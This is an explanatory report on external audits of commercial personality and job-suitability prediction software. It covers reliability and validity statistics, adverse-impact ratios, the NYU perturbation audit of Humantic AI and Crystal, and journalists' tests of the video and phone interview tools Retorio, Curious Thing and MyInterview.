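# Auditing commercial personality and suitability prediction systems from outside the vendor

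## What do these systems predict, and what can an outsider see?

Personality and suitability prediction systems are software that converts information about a person into a score, which an organization uses to decide how to treat that person. Employers buy them to sort job applicants based on résumés, games or recorded interviews. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and universities use them to flag students who may be cheating in an online exam. This report calls the company that builds and sells the software the vendor, and the organization that acts on the scores the deployer.

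Employers use these systems heavily in hiring, though the figures tend to come from people with a commercial interest. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, cite an estimate by the chief executive of the job site ZipRecruiter that software reads at least three quarters of all résumés. Applicants rarely have a choice about this, and employers typically do not tell them it is happening. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

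An external audit is a test of such a system by people who are independent of the vendor and do not collaborate with it. How much they can conclude depends on whether there is a true answer to compare the score with, and on how much of the process they can see.

### From résumé to decision

When an applicant for a sales job uploads a résumé, the vendor's software breaks the file into features, which are measurable properties such as vocabulary, job titles and sentence length. Features from a game might be reaction times, and those from a video might be the cadence of the voice and the movements of the face. A statistical model, which the vendor has usually fitted to data on earlier people, combines the features into one or more scores. The employer sets a threshold, the software recommends the applicants above it, and a recruiter decides whom to call. This process discards a great deal of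 information. For example, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes how one vendor, 8 and Above, turned a 30-second video cover letter into scores on more than 60 traits and then into a single number for the client.

The applicant sees only the file they submitted and the reply they received. The employer sees the résumé, the score and its own threshold, but usually not the features or how much each one counts. The vendor sees the features and the model, but may never learn whom the employer hired or how those hires performed. Even the vendor's view of the model can be incomplete, since Raghavan and colleagues note that firms selling video assessments often buy their facial analysis from a third party and lack the means to audit it thoroughly. An outsider starts with roughly what the applicant has, plus the vendor's marketing.

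The same software could lead to very different results for applicants, depending on which score and cutoff the employer chooses. Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, both rank candidates by how closely they match an ideal that the employer helps to define. Rhea and colleagues imagine one employer who interviews everyone with a match score above 90%, and another who ranks applicants on predicted "Steadiness" and discards all but the top 25 before anyone reads a résumé.

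### Whether the truth ever comes out

Personality is the hardest case. These products often use two models of it. The Big Five describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and DiSC by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI reports both. Crystal reports only DiSC, as percentages that add up to 100, so raising a candidate's score on one trait must lower the score on at least one other.

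Psychologists have studied the Big Five far more than DiSC, and some accept it for personnel selection, although others find that personality scores predict job performance poorly. DiSC has little published support as a hiring test. Its producer's web page *Is DiSC® a good tool for hiring?* describes the profiles as "not recommended for pre-employment screening" because they do not measure the skills or aptitudes that a job needs. The page then recommends a different product for hiring, so the company has an interest in giving this advice. Other sellers of DISC tests disagree. In *Can DISC Be Used for Hiring?* (2026), TTI Success Insights says the tests can be used with the right provider, but concedes that DISC was not originally intended for screening.

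There is no definitive measure of a trait such as steadiness, so a vendor can only compare its scores with those from another personality test, and tests of the same trait do not agree perfectly. Crystal bases its advertised accuracy of 80% on comparisons with "verified profiles" and on users' own ratings. The ratings are weak evidence because people readily accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate.

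Predictions of job fit can be checked against how employees later perform, but someone has to choose what counts as performing well. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors generally left this choice to the client, who might pick sales figures, length of stay or performance reviews, and reviews can be biased against minorities. The larger difficulty is that an employer sees only how the people it hires perform. If it hires 20 of 200 applicants, it cannot compare the other 180 scores with job performance, including the scores of anyone the system may have wrongly rejected.

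Credit scoring has the same gap, though its outcome is clearer because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. The lender seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Exam monitoring is closer to personality prediction. The software flags suspected cheating, and nobody learns about the cheating it misses. A human reviewer watches the flagged recording, but the reviewer's verdict is also a judgment unless the student confesses or hard evidence turns up.

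### How auditors measure a score

Reliability is how consistent a measurement remains when conditions that should not affect it change, such as file format or date. Each such condition is called a facet. Suppose a system ranks five applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from their PDF résumés, and ranks the same people 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from Word versions of the same text. The usual rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each applicant moved and n is the number of applicants. Four applicants moved one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

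Rhea and colleagues take their standard from the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, who accept a reliability of 0.80 for comparing groups but want at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. The example shows why the higher standard matters, since an employer who interviews only the top candidate would choose a different person depending on the file format.

A test's validity is how well it measures or predicts what its seller says it does. US guidelines on hiring tests accept three kinds of evidence for validity. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with later job performance, content validity means that the test resembles the work, and construct validity means that the test measures some underlying characteristic the job requires. As an example of criterion validity, if 30 of 50 high-scoring salespeople meet their targets after a year, and 20 of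 50 low-scoring ones do, the correlation between scoring high and meeting the target is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which is weak.

Reliability limits validity. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the true score's share of the total variance. A score therefore cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 caps validity at 0.80. High reliability does not make a score valid, however. A score based on the number of letters in an applicant's surname would be perfectly reliable but worthless. An outsider who can measure only reliability can therefore sometimes show that a system is unfit for its purpose, but never that it works.

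Fairness testing in the United States mostly uses two other numbers, the selection rate and the impact ratio. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a system passes, and an impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the men's impact ratio is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The men would need a selection rate of at least 0.48 to meet the 0.8 threshold.

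The rule is a rough guide. Under the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small. The ratio also depends on the deployer's cut-off. Suppose four applicants from one group score 95, 92, 85 and 70, and four from another score 93, 88, 86 and 60. The second group's impact ratio is 0.5 with a cut-off of 90 and 1.0 with a cut-off of 80. An auditor who has the scores but not the cut-off cannot tell which ratio applies.

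A good impact ratio also does not mean that a test is accurate. A lottery would, on average, select every group at the same rate, but it would predict nothing. A test can pass the four-fifths rule while ranking the members of one group much less accurately than those of another, a problem called differential validity.

### Levels of access

Which of these quantities an outsider can calculate depends on what the outsider can get hold of.

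| What the outsider has | What it can settle | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims (websites, white papers, webinars) | What the vendor promises and what evidence it offers | Whether the promises are true |
| A purchased account | Whether scores hold steady across formats, sources and dates; whether changing one detail moves them | Whether scores predict performance; how deployers use them |
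| Invented applicants in a live process | Whether matched people get different treatment | Whether the software, the threshold or the recruiter caused the difference |
| Outcome data | Selection rates, impact ratios, and criterion validity among the people accepted | How the people rejected would have done |
| Source code and model | Which features count, and whether any stands in for race or sex | How real applicants fare, unless data come with the code |
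| Compelled disclosure | Whatever the order or legal right covers, which may include the vendor's internal studies | Everything outside its scope |

A purchased account gives auditors black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and read outputs but can't see the code, the training data or the model's parameters. That is enough for a perturbation study, in which auditors change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed and measure how the score changes. Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal this way. In a sock-puppet audit, auditors submit made-up people or accounts to a live system, and in a correspondence study, they send matched fictitious applications to real employers and compare the replies.

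The rows are not ranked by how much they reveal. Someone with the source code and no applicants may know less about how a system treats people than someone with a few hundred fake résumés. Auditors also usually get access to code by agreement with the vendor. That makes the audit cooperative, like the one that the game-based hiring firm pymetrics arranged, and raises the question of who set its terms. Compelled disclosure is a way to get the other kinds of material, open mainly to courts, regulators and people with a legal right to their own data.

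### What vendors disclosed, and what has changed

Anyone can get the information in the top row of the table, and Raghavan and colleagues examined how much it reveals. They started with 322 recruiting companies and removed those that had no English-language website, did not assess candidates at the screening stage, had no evident predictive technology, or provided too little information to judge. This left 18 vendors. In April 2019 the researchers followed every internal link on each vendor's site, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. They did not request sales demonstrations because they wanted to know what was public.

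Thirteen of the 18 vendors surveyed gave no information about validation, and two more said only that they had done it. Of the remaining three, Good&Co provided the best evidence. It published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, but nothing comparable for the algorithm that recommended candidates on "culture fit". Vendors were much more willing to discuss bias. Fifteen mentioned it in some form, seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three cited the four-fifths rule by name. The survey covered only websites, so some of the vendors that gave no information about validation may well have had studies they didn't post.

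The law may explain the imbalance. The 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, require an employer to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor that adjusts its model until the selection rates are close enough spares its clients that duty, and validation becomes a business decision. Several vendors described building a model, checking it for adverse impact, removing or down-weighting the features most closely correlated with the protected characteristic, and checking again.

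Some disclosure has since become compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to the people they screen. The law focuses on bias, though, and vendors still disclosed too little about validity when Rhea and colleagues examined two of them. Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80 to 100% without explaining how it measured this, and neither company released its training data or described how it collected them.

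Federal policy has moved the other way. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reports that the EEOC decided to close, by the end of September 2025, almost all pending complaints based solely on disparate impact, the legal claim built on adverse impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then deleted them from its hiring regulations. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its version too and has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

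The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact after rescission, because it is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A separate EEOC proposal, which had yet to go through public comment in July 2026, may be more worrying for outside auditors. It would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyze hiring tests by race, sex and ethnicity, and without such records nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a real employer.

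## How does a perturbation study test a personality score?

An outsider without access to an employer's records can still subscribe to the software. A team at New York University did this with Humantic AI and Crystal between November 2020 and September 2021. The researchers gave each product pairs of inputs that differed in one respect, such as the file format of a résumé, and measured how much the personality scores changed.

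Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* that they chose Humantic AI and Crystal because both products accept text that is easy to alter, take several kinds of input and return numbers. Humantic AI also advertised Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as customers, and Crystal claimed 90% of the Fortune 500, though neither company distinguished customers using its product for hiring from those using it for other purposes, such as sales.

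### What the vendors take for granted

The team took no position on whether personality traits are real or whether they predict how well someone does a job. It asked what would have to be true for the products to work as sold, and settled on three assumptions that an outsider can test:

- A score stays the same across file types and other details that have nothing to do with the job.
- A score stays the same across sources that the vendor treats as interchangeable, such as a résumé and a LinkedIn profile.
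- The same input receives the same score at a later date.

Psychologists already check questionnaires for all three properties, under the names parallel forms reliability, cross-situational consistency and test-retest reliability.

The vendors' marketing shows that they rely on these assumptions. Crystal's *The #1 Leader in Personality AI* offers to predict anyone's personality "from a LinkedIn profile or resume". Humantic AI has advertised that it needs only a LinkedIn address, a Twitter handle or an email address. Both products let an employer rank people in one list even if the software scored some from résumés and others from LinkedIn. Neither vendor told customers how long a score remained valid.

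Testing a vendor's own assumptions makes the results harder to dismiss. A company can answer a critic of personality testing by citing psychologists who support it, but citing them doesn't rebut evidence that its product gives one person two different scores. In ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024), Julia Stoyanovich, one of the researchers, said that the tools "do not live up to their own expectations".

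### Building the pairs

Auditors first describe the system's inputs, its outputs, and how employers use it. They then choose facets that should not affect the score, build pairs of inputs that differ in only one facet, and compare the two sets of scores.

The team chose five facets for Humantic AI and Crystal. Three concern the input: its file format, its source, and whether a résumé contains the applicant's LinkedIn URL. The other two are dates. Algorithm-time is when the software scores an input, and participant-time is when the person produced it. Scoring one saved résumé in March and again in April changes only algorithm-time. Scoring someone's live LinkedIn page in January and again in August changes both, because the person may have edited the page and the vendor may have updated the model.

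Ninety-four graduate students in technical subjects at the university supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter handles. In return, they could see their own scores. The team made several versions of each résumé, including a PDF, a Word file, raw text, a copy without names and contact details, and a copy with the LinkedIn address inserted at the top. Nine months of Humantic AI cost $2,250 and the Crystal memberships cost $754, so the software for the whole audit cost about $3,000.

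### Two ways for scores to move

The team used two main measures of stability. Rank-order stability shows whether candidates keep their places relative to one another. The team measured it with the rank correlation between scores from the two versions of the input, and took 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as desirable, following Nunnally and Bernstein's standards for decisions about individuals. Locational stability shows whether one version tends to produce higher scores than the other.

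A system can have either property without the other. Suppose two systems give five candidates the same scores from their résumés, but different ones from LinkedIn:

| Candidate | Résumé, both systems | LinkedIn, system A | LinkedIn, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Chloe | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| Dev | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Ed | 90 | 70 | 80 |

System A keeps everyone in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1.0, but everyone scores 20 points lower from LinkedIn than from a résumé. An employer who scored Ed from LinkedIn and Dev from a résumé would wrongly rank Dev above Ed. System B gives the same five scores from either source, so the average and the median stay at 70, but the order changes so much that the rank correlation is only 0.30, and Chloe moves from third place to first.

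The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check for a shift like system A's. The test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the upward and downward ones balance. It gives a p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if there were no real shift. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but that threshold is too lenient when they run many tests. The team ran 99 such tests on Humantic AI, so at 0.05 it could expect about five false alarms even if nothing had shifted.

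The study therefore applied two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0005 for Humantic AI's 99 tests and 0.0025 for Crystal's 20. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real shifts in a small sample. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step, so the threshold for the tenth smallest of 99 is about 0.005. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts.

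The team also measured total change, which is the sum of how far each of a person's scores moved, divided by the largest possible sum. If Crystal's four percentages for someone went from 5, 10, 25 and 60 to 5, 10, 60 and 25, the changes would add up to 70 out of a possible 200, or 0.35.

Rhea and colleagues released their anonymized data and an open-source software library that calculates all of these measures from two sets of scores. Anyone can check their figures or apply the method to another product. The library does not create the paired inputs, so auditors still have to create those themselves, which is the slowest part.

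### Which changes mattered

The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlation among the traits each product reports.

| What differed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | No test | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.394 |
| Nothing (same résumé twice in a row) | 1.000 | Above 0.999 |
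| 31 days between scorings of the same résumé | 1.000 | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| 7 to 10 months between scorings of a LinkedIn page | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |
| 7 to 9 months between scorings of a Twitter account | Not applicable | 1.000 |

Crystal's scores were not consistent enough across file formats. The correlation between scores from PDF and raw text was 0.822 for Dominance and 0.826 for Influence, both below the 0.90 minimum, while Steadiness and Conscientiousness fell between 0.90 and 0.95. Humantic AI did far better, but its test was easier because the team compared PDF with Word files, both of which Humantic AI accepts.

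Crystal's scores came in clusters, which was part of its trouble. Nobody in the sample had a Steadiness score between 40 and 50, though many scored in the twenties and others between 55 and 65. A small change in the input could push someone across the gap. Two people went from about 30 to about 60 when the team replaced raw text with a PDF, and two others moved just as far in the opposite direction. Such moves roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only averages would have missed the problem. The median for Dominance was 5 in every run, and the median for Steadiness was always 22 or 23.

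The paper reports no significant shift in Crystal's scores on any facet. This appears to be an error, because the published p-value for the difference in Influence scores between résumé and LinkedIn is 0.0012, below the team's threshold of 0.0025. The shift was probably small, as the median Influence score was 10 throughout.

Adding a LinkedIn address to a résumé shifted Humantic AI's scores substantially. The median Extraversion score rose from 4.14 to 6.38 on a ten-point scale, and the median Dominance score fell from 6.90 to 5.65. An employer looking for extraverts would therefore tend to favor applicants who included the address. The order of candidates changed even more. The correlation between Extraversion scores with and without the address was only 0.077, so one barely predicted the other.

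One of Humantic AI's results looks worse than it should, and another looks better. The team's summary lists the product as unstable over 31 days, although every correlation in that test was above 0.95. It failed only because the median Openness score fell from 6.15 to 6.13, a drop that was statistically significant under the more lenient correction but that no employer would notice. The perfect result for Twitter is somewhat suspect. People usually keep posting, so identical scores after seven to nine months may mean that the software returned a stored result. The Twitter test also covered only 21 accounts, because Humantic AI produced no profile for the other 11.

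Humantic AI also gave three people slightly different scores when the team submitted identical résumés twice in a row. The scores differed by at most 0.5% of the possible range. The differences could come from randomness in the model or from the model updating itself with every prediction. Updating would worry an auditor more, because each test could then change the system being tested.

### The link between email addresses and LinkedIn profiles

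Early in the audit, the team noticed that Humantic AI often gave a person the same profile from LinkedIn as from a résumé containing their LinkedIn address, and suspected that the software was ignoring the résumé. The researchers submitted documents containing both an email address and a LinkedIn address, then PDFs that were blank except for the email address. They used their own accounts to avoid exposing the participants. The blank PDFs received the same personality scores as the original documents, and the resulting profiles showed names, photographs and job histories that appeared only on LinkedIn.

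Humantic AI had stored a lasting link between the email address and the LinkedIn address, and it used that link no matter how different the next résumé was. The email address didn't have to belong to the applicant. When one participant listed contact details for references, the software linked a reference's email address to the participant's LinkedIn profile. It still gave profiles built from such a résumé a confidence score of 100%. In a separate test with celebrities' Twitter accounts, it connected a pop star to a software engineer with the same name.

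A résumé could also affect the score of a linked LinkedIn profile. After the software had made a link, the researchers submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", and the profile's score changed. Rhea and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. In principle, someone who knew a rival's email address might be able to change the rival's score by uploading a made-up résumé.

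If Humantic AI ignores a résumé and looks up a stored profile instead, two versions of the résumé will get the same score, and the product will look more stable than it is. The team therefore removed names, email addresses and links from the résumés it used in later Humantic AI tests. Crystal showed no sign of linking résumés to stored profiles.

Humantic AI's website had an opt-out form, but it did not seem to work. After the team entered participants' details in the form, the old scores stayed on the team's dashboard. When the team submitted the same details from a new account, the software produced new scores. It also produced profiles from LinkedIn pages that their owners had deactivated. Rhea and colleagues suggest that this may have violated the right to deletion under California's consumer privacy law.

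### Does instability make a score invalid?

The paper concludes that neither product can count as a valid testing instrument. This is a stronger claim than that the scores are unstable, and the mathematics only partly supports it.

The square-root cap on validity comes from treating an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E. Suppose the PDF gives X₁ = T + E₁ and the raw text gives X₂ = T + E₂, with unrelated errors of equal size. The two scores then have only T in common, and their correlation equals var(T)/var(X), which is the reliability. If the errors are also unrelated to job performance, Y, then X can predict Y only through T, and

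corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability.

Because corr(T, Y) cannot exceed 1, a score's validity cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between its two versions. Crystal's Dominance scores correlate at 0.822 between file formats, which limits their validity to about 0.91, and at 0.233 between résumé and LinkedIn, which limits it to about 0.48. For Humantic AI's Extraversion scores with and without a LinkedIn address, the limit is about 0.28.

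A cap of 0.91 rules out almost nothing, and even 0.48 is higher than personality tests usually achieve when predicting job performance. The judgment about file format therefore depends on a professional standard for how consistent a test should be when people use it to make decisions about someone's future.

A minimum correlation matters because changing the file format can change who gets rejected. Suppose an employer rejects everyone in the bottom half and scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.822, about one in five of the people who pass with one format would fail with the other. With a correlation of 0.233, more than four in ten would fail, compared with five in ten by pure chance. Even at the accepted minimum of 0.90, about one in seven would fail. A rejected applicant could reasonably object to any of these rates, though they are only a rough guide because Crystal's clustered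 scores don't follow a bell curve.

The caps also assume that the two inputs are equivalent forms of one test. This is reasonable for a PDF and the raw text of the same résumé, but much less certain for a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, which people write for different readers and with different content. Crystal may also have analyzed them differently. The company says its software examines writing style when there is enough text and otherwise relies on attributes such as job title, employer and location.

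If the forms are not equivalent, one source could produce valid scores and the other noise, or both could be valid to some degree. Suppose performance depends on two qualities, and résumés reveal one while LinkedIn reveals the other. What looked like error in each score would then help to predict performance, and the square-root cap would no longer apply. The only remaining limit is that the three correlations must be mutually consistent. If both scores predict performance equally well and correlate with each other at r, neither can correlate with performance above √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.79 when r is 0.233.

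A vendor could defend its scores by arguing that résumés and LinkedIn profiles measure different things. If they do, it makes no sense to rank one applicant's résumé score against another's LinkedIn score, and both products allowed employers to do that. The audit is therefore strong evidence against treating the sources as interchangeable, but it does not show whether scores from a single source, used consistently, predict anything.

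Testing whether a personality score predicts performance requires data on how people perform. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) studied personality scores that chatbots inferred in a real hiring process, and found that the scores had lower predictive validity than conventional tests. That result concerns a different kind of product, but it is the kind of evidence that paired résumés cannot provide.

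### Other explanations for the results

Some of the comparisons changed more than one thing at once. The team scored Crystal's PDFs between November 2020 and mid-January 2021, but the raw text only at the end of March. It argued that the delay didn't matter because Crystal gave identical scores to the same text a month apart, but that shows only that the model for text didn't change during April 2021. If Crystal updated its model between January and March, that could explain some of the difference between formats. For Crystal, the comparison between résumés and LinkedIn is stronger because the team scored both on the same day.

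Humantic AI scored the de-identified résumés and the LinkedIn profiles about four months apart. The team also had scores for the original résumés from the same period as the LinkedIn scores, but 57 of those 84 résumés contained a LinkedIn address, which would inflate the agreement between the two sources. The cleanest comparison available for Humantic AI is therefore among the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, where the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297. This sample is too small to estimate the correlation for any one trait precisely, but none of the nine correlations was close to 0.90.

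The result for adding a LinkedIn address is stronger than the paper suggests. The two runs were four months apart according to the main text, but only about two weeks apart according to the dates in the appendix. Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés correlated at 0.962 or higher after a month, so a two-week gap can hardly explain a drop in correlation to 0.077.

It is less clear that the software simply read the LinkedIn page instead of the résumé, because scores from résumés with a LinkedIn address correlated with the earlier LinkedIn scores at only 0.156 to 0.702. The team attributes the mismatch to the four months between those runs, during which participants could have edited their pages.

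The longest comparisons are harder to interpret because the participants may have changed. Over seven to ten months, a graduate student might finish a degree, start a job and rewrite a LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI's two sets of Dominance scores correlated at only 0.225. A good test should register real changes in personality, but it seems unlikely that so many people changed so much in under a year. More likely, the profiles changed, the model changed, or both. The audit cannot separate these explanations because the products read live pages. An auditor who saved the text of each page and scored it again later could tell how much of the movement came from the model.

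The sample of 89 résumés was small, but large enough to support some of the main findings. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for Crystal's 0.822 at roughly 0.74 to 0.88, entirely below the minimum. The interval for Steadiness, at 0.918, is about 0.88 to 0.95, so that trait may or may not meet the minimum. Findings about subgroups are weaker. Humantic AI's scores were slightly less stable over a month for the 33 participants whose first language was not English, but two people's résumés accounted for the difference.

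The participants were also similar to one another. Their average age was 26, 88% were studying for a master's degree, and all were in computing or data science. This similarity can lower measured reliability, which depends on how much the people in a sample differ. If random error and the true scores of similar applicants each have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.5. In a more varied group, whose true scores have a variance of 3, the same software would have a reliability of 0.75. The products might therefore be more reliable across the whole population. But applicants for a single job are often alike too, and the team chose its sample partly for that reason.

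The audit covered only the trait scores, not the written profiles that employers also read or the "job fit" and "match" scores, because the team did not know how employers define an ideal candidate or where they set their thresholds. The team could not determine how many people lost an interview because of a file format, or whether the instability harmed some groups more than others.

### Humantic AI's offer

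One week into the tests, Humantic AI representatives figured out that the team was conducting an audit and proposed collaborating. The researchers declined because they wanted to avoid a conflict of interest and stay free to criticize the product. The same concerns arise in audits that vendors agree to host.

By refusing, the team gave up possible access to the training data, features and model parameters. Some of that material might have answered questions the audit had to leave open. For example, a record of model updates would have shown whether the software changed between runs, and the code would have shown why identical résumés could receive different scores.

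The company's discovery of the test also casts doubt on the results, because it could have adjusted its product in response. Rhea and colleagues had no reason to think that Humantic AI did so, but could not rule it out. Any adjustment would presumably have aimed to make the product look better, so it is unlikely to explain the poor results. It could more plausibly have affected the tests that Humantic AI passed.

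### What the companies claim in 2026

Neither company appears to have published a reply to the audit. Both still sell personality predictions, and both now advertise higher accuracy.

Humantic AI now mainly serves sales teams, who use its profiles to decide how to approach a buyer. On the web page for its *People Research Agent*, the company claims to be more than 87% accurate on personality, against 65 to 70% for a general-purpose language model. The product still reports DISC and Big Five scores and attaches a confidence score to each profile. In an undated product summary, the company also lists recruiting teams among those it helps.

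The page doesn't define accuracy, so the 87% is hard to interpret. If 80% of the people in a test group had the same DISC type, a program that assigned that type to everybody would be 80% accurate. To support an earlier claim, Humantic AI cited a paper by the industrial psychologist Tom Janz, which the company said showed a higher correlation with observed behavior than IBM's Watson achieved. Correlation with behavior is more useful evidence, but it would not show whether a candidate's score stays stable when the source changes.

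Crystal now presents itself mainly as a coaching service for people who answer its questionnaires. It reports that 93.3% of 22,902 accuracy ratings from friends and colleagues were four or five out of five, and states that these ratings "are not a scientific validity study". The ratings are of questionnaire results, so they don't support predictions made from a résumé or LinkedIn page. A harder test would be to show each friend the person's profile and a stranger's, and ask which fits the person better.

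Crystal still makes predictions, however. ZoomInfo's *Crystal Knows Review 2026* lists a hiring product that analyzes candidates' behavioral fit, though ZoomInfo sells sales software itself and so has a commercial interest in the review. Crystal's *Personality API methodology*, which covers the service that supplies predictions to other companies' software, claims about 85% accuracy, up from the 80% Crystal advertised at the time of the audit. The figure again comes from people's reports about themselves and their peers.

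The methodology page reveals more about the model than outsiders could see in 2021. It lists the job titles, skills and industries that push a prediction toward each trait. "Waitress" counts toward Influence, "Nanny" toward Steadiness and "Virtualization" strongly toward Dominance. Some of the weights look odd. "Publicist" and "Import/Export" both have a weight of 28.97 for Conscientiousness, and many unrelated entries share a weight of 1.35 for Steadiness, which may mean that Crystal has little data on them. An auditor could also use the list to choose new pairs to test, such as two copies of a résumé that differ only in whether the applicant worked as a waitress or a waiter.

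## What have tests of video, voice and language-model scorers found?

The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal checked whether scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed. A program that gave everyone 70 out of 100 would pass that check, so a good score must also change when something relevant does, such as the applicant's skill. Let s(c, p) be the score of a person with competence c who presents it in manner p. Invariance requires that s(c, p) = s(c, p′) for any other presentation p′, and sensitivity requires that s(c′, p) > s(c, p) whenever c′ > c.

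Journalists and campaigners have tried both checks on interview and résumé software that anyone can sign up for. Academics have mostly run them on language models that they prompt themselves, which allows larger samples but doesn't show what a vendor's product would do.

### Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that inferred a Big Five profile from a recorded interview. Its developers said it analyzed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. In February 2021, reporters at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of the software that used several hundred video clips.

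Changing only one thing is harder in a video than in a résumé, because nobody gives the same performance twice. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide for journalists, describes two ways the team dealt with this. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. Video producers also edited recordings of a diverse group of people, changing one factor at a time. The edited clips are better evidence because the performance in them is identical. A slightly different smile could explain some of the change in the actress's scores. Several takes in the same outfit would show how much her scores varied without a change of clothes.

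The guide reports that the scores sometimes differed considerably. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian participant more conscientious and less neurotic in front of a bookshelf or a picture than in front of a plain wall. When the team darkened a Black woman's video, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Inverse doesn't give the size of these shifts, so it is hard to tell how often they would change who gets an interview.

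Changes to the sound had little effect. If those changes made the answer worse, this could mean that a product supposed to analyze speech was not sensitive enough, but the software should not respond to differences caused only by a cheap microphone.

Retorio did not dispute the findings. It told the reporters that such factors count in the assessment "just like in a normal job interview". That reply is awkward because companies in this market sell objectivity, and employers hope to remove influences such as a recruiter's reaction to a bookshelf. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger later said he did not know the details of the test, and that the product assisted recruiters and was not an automatic filter.

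Retorio has also claimed on its website that it counts only factors within the applicant's control and assesses people regardless of skin color, gender or age, citing tests on a dataset of about 100,000 people. Equal average scores across groups would be compatible with the reporters' findings, since a product can produce them and still penalize anyone with poor lighting. The company now describes itself as an AI coaching platform for sales and service teams.

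### English scores for answers in German

In *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review, the journalists Schellmann and Wall mainly tested sensitivity. They advertised a fake office job on Curious Thing, which interviews applicants by phone, and on MyInterview, which records them on video. Schellmann then applied for it.

In her first interview on Curious Thing, Schellmann gave ordinary answers in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then repeated the interview, answering every question by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and scored 6. A third interview, also in German, scored 6 again. The speaker, the job and the questions stayed the same, but the language and the content both changed. Changing both would normally make the comparison hard to interpret, but it matters little here because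 either change should have lowered the score. The 2.5-point drop shows that the score was not completely insensitive to these changes, but Schellmann still received two thirds of the marks for English competency without answering in English.

MyInterview rated the German reading a 73% match for the job, which put Schellmann in the top half of the applicants the journalists recruited. This was a single interview, and the article gives no score for her answers in English, so the size of any drop is unknown. The software transcribed the German as English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A recruiter would have had to open the transcript to notice the problem.

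Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice and not from what she said. If so, there was little reason for the score to fall, since her voice hadn't changed. But this defense depends on intonation being a reliable indicator of personality. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, told the journalists that it isn't and that employers should not use it. Curious Thing's co-founder Han Xu said that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result a valuable data point.

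### What one failure can prove

Schellmann got 6 out of 9 for competence in English from Curious Thing's software without speaking any English in the interview. This one result is enough to show that the score doesn't measure only competence in English. The second German interview makes a random glitch less likely but adds little else, because the same person read from the same text.

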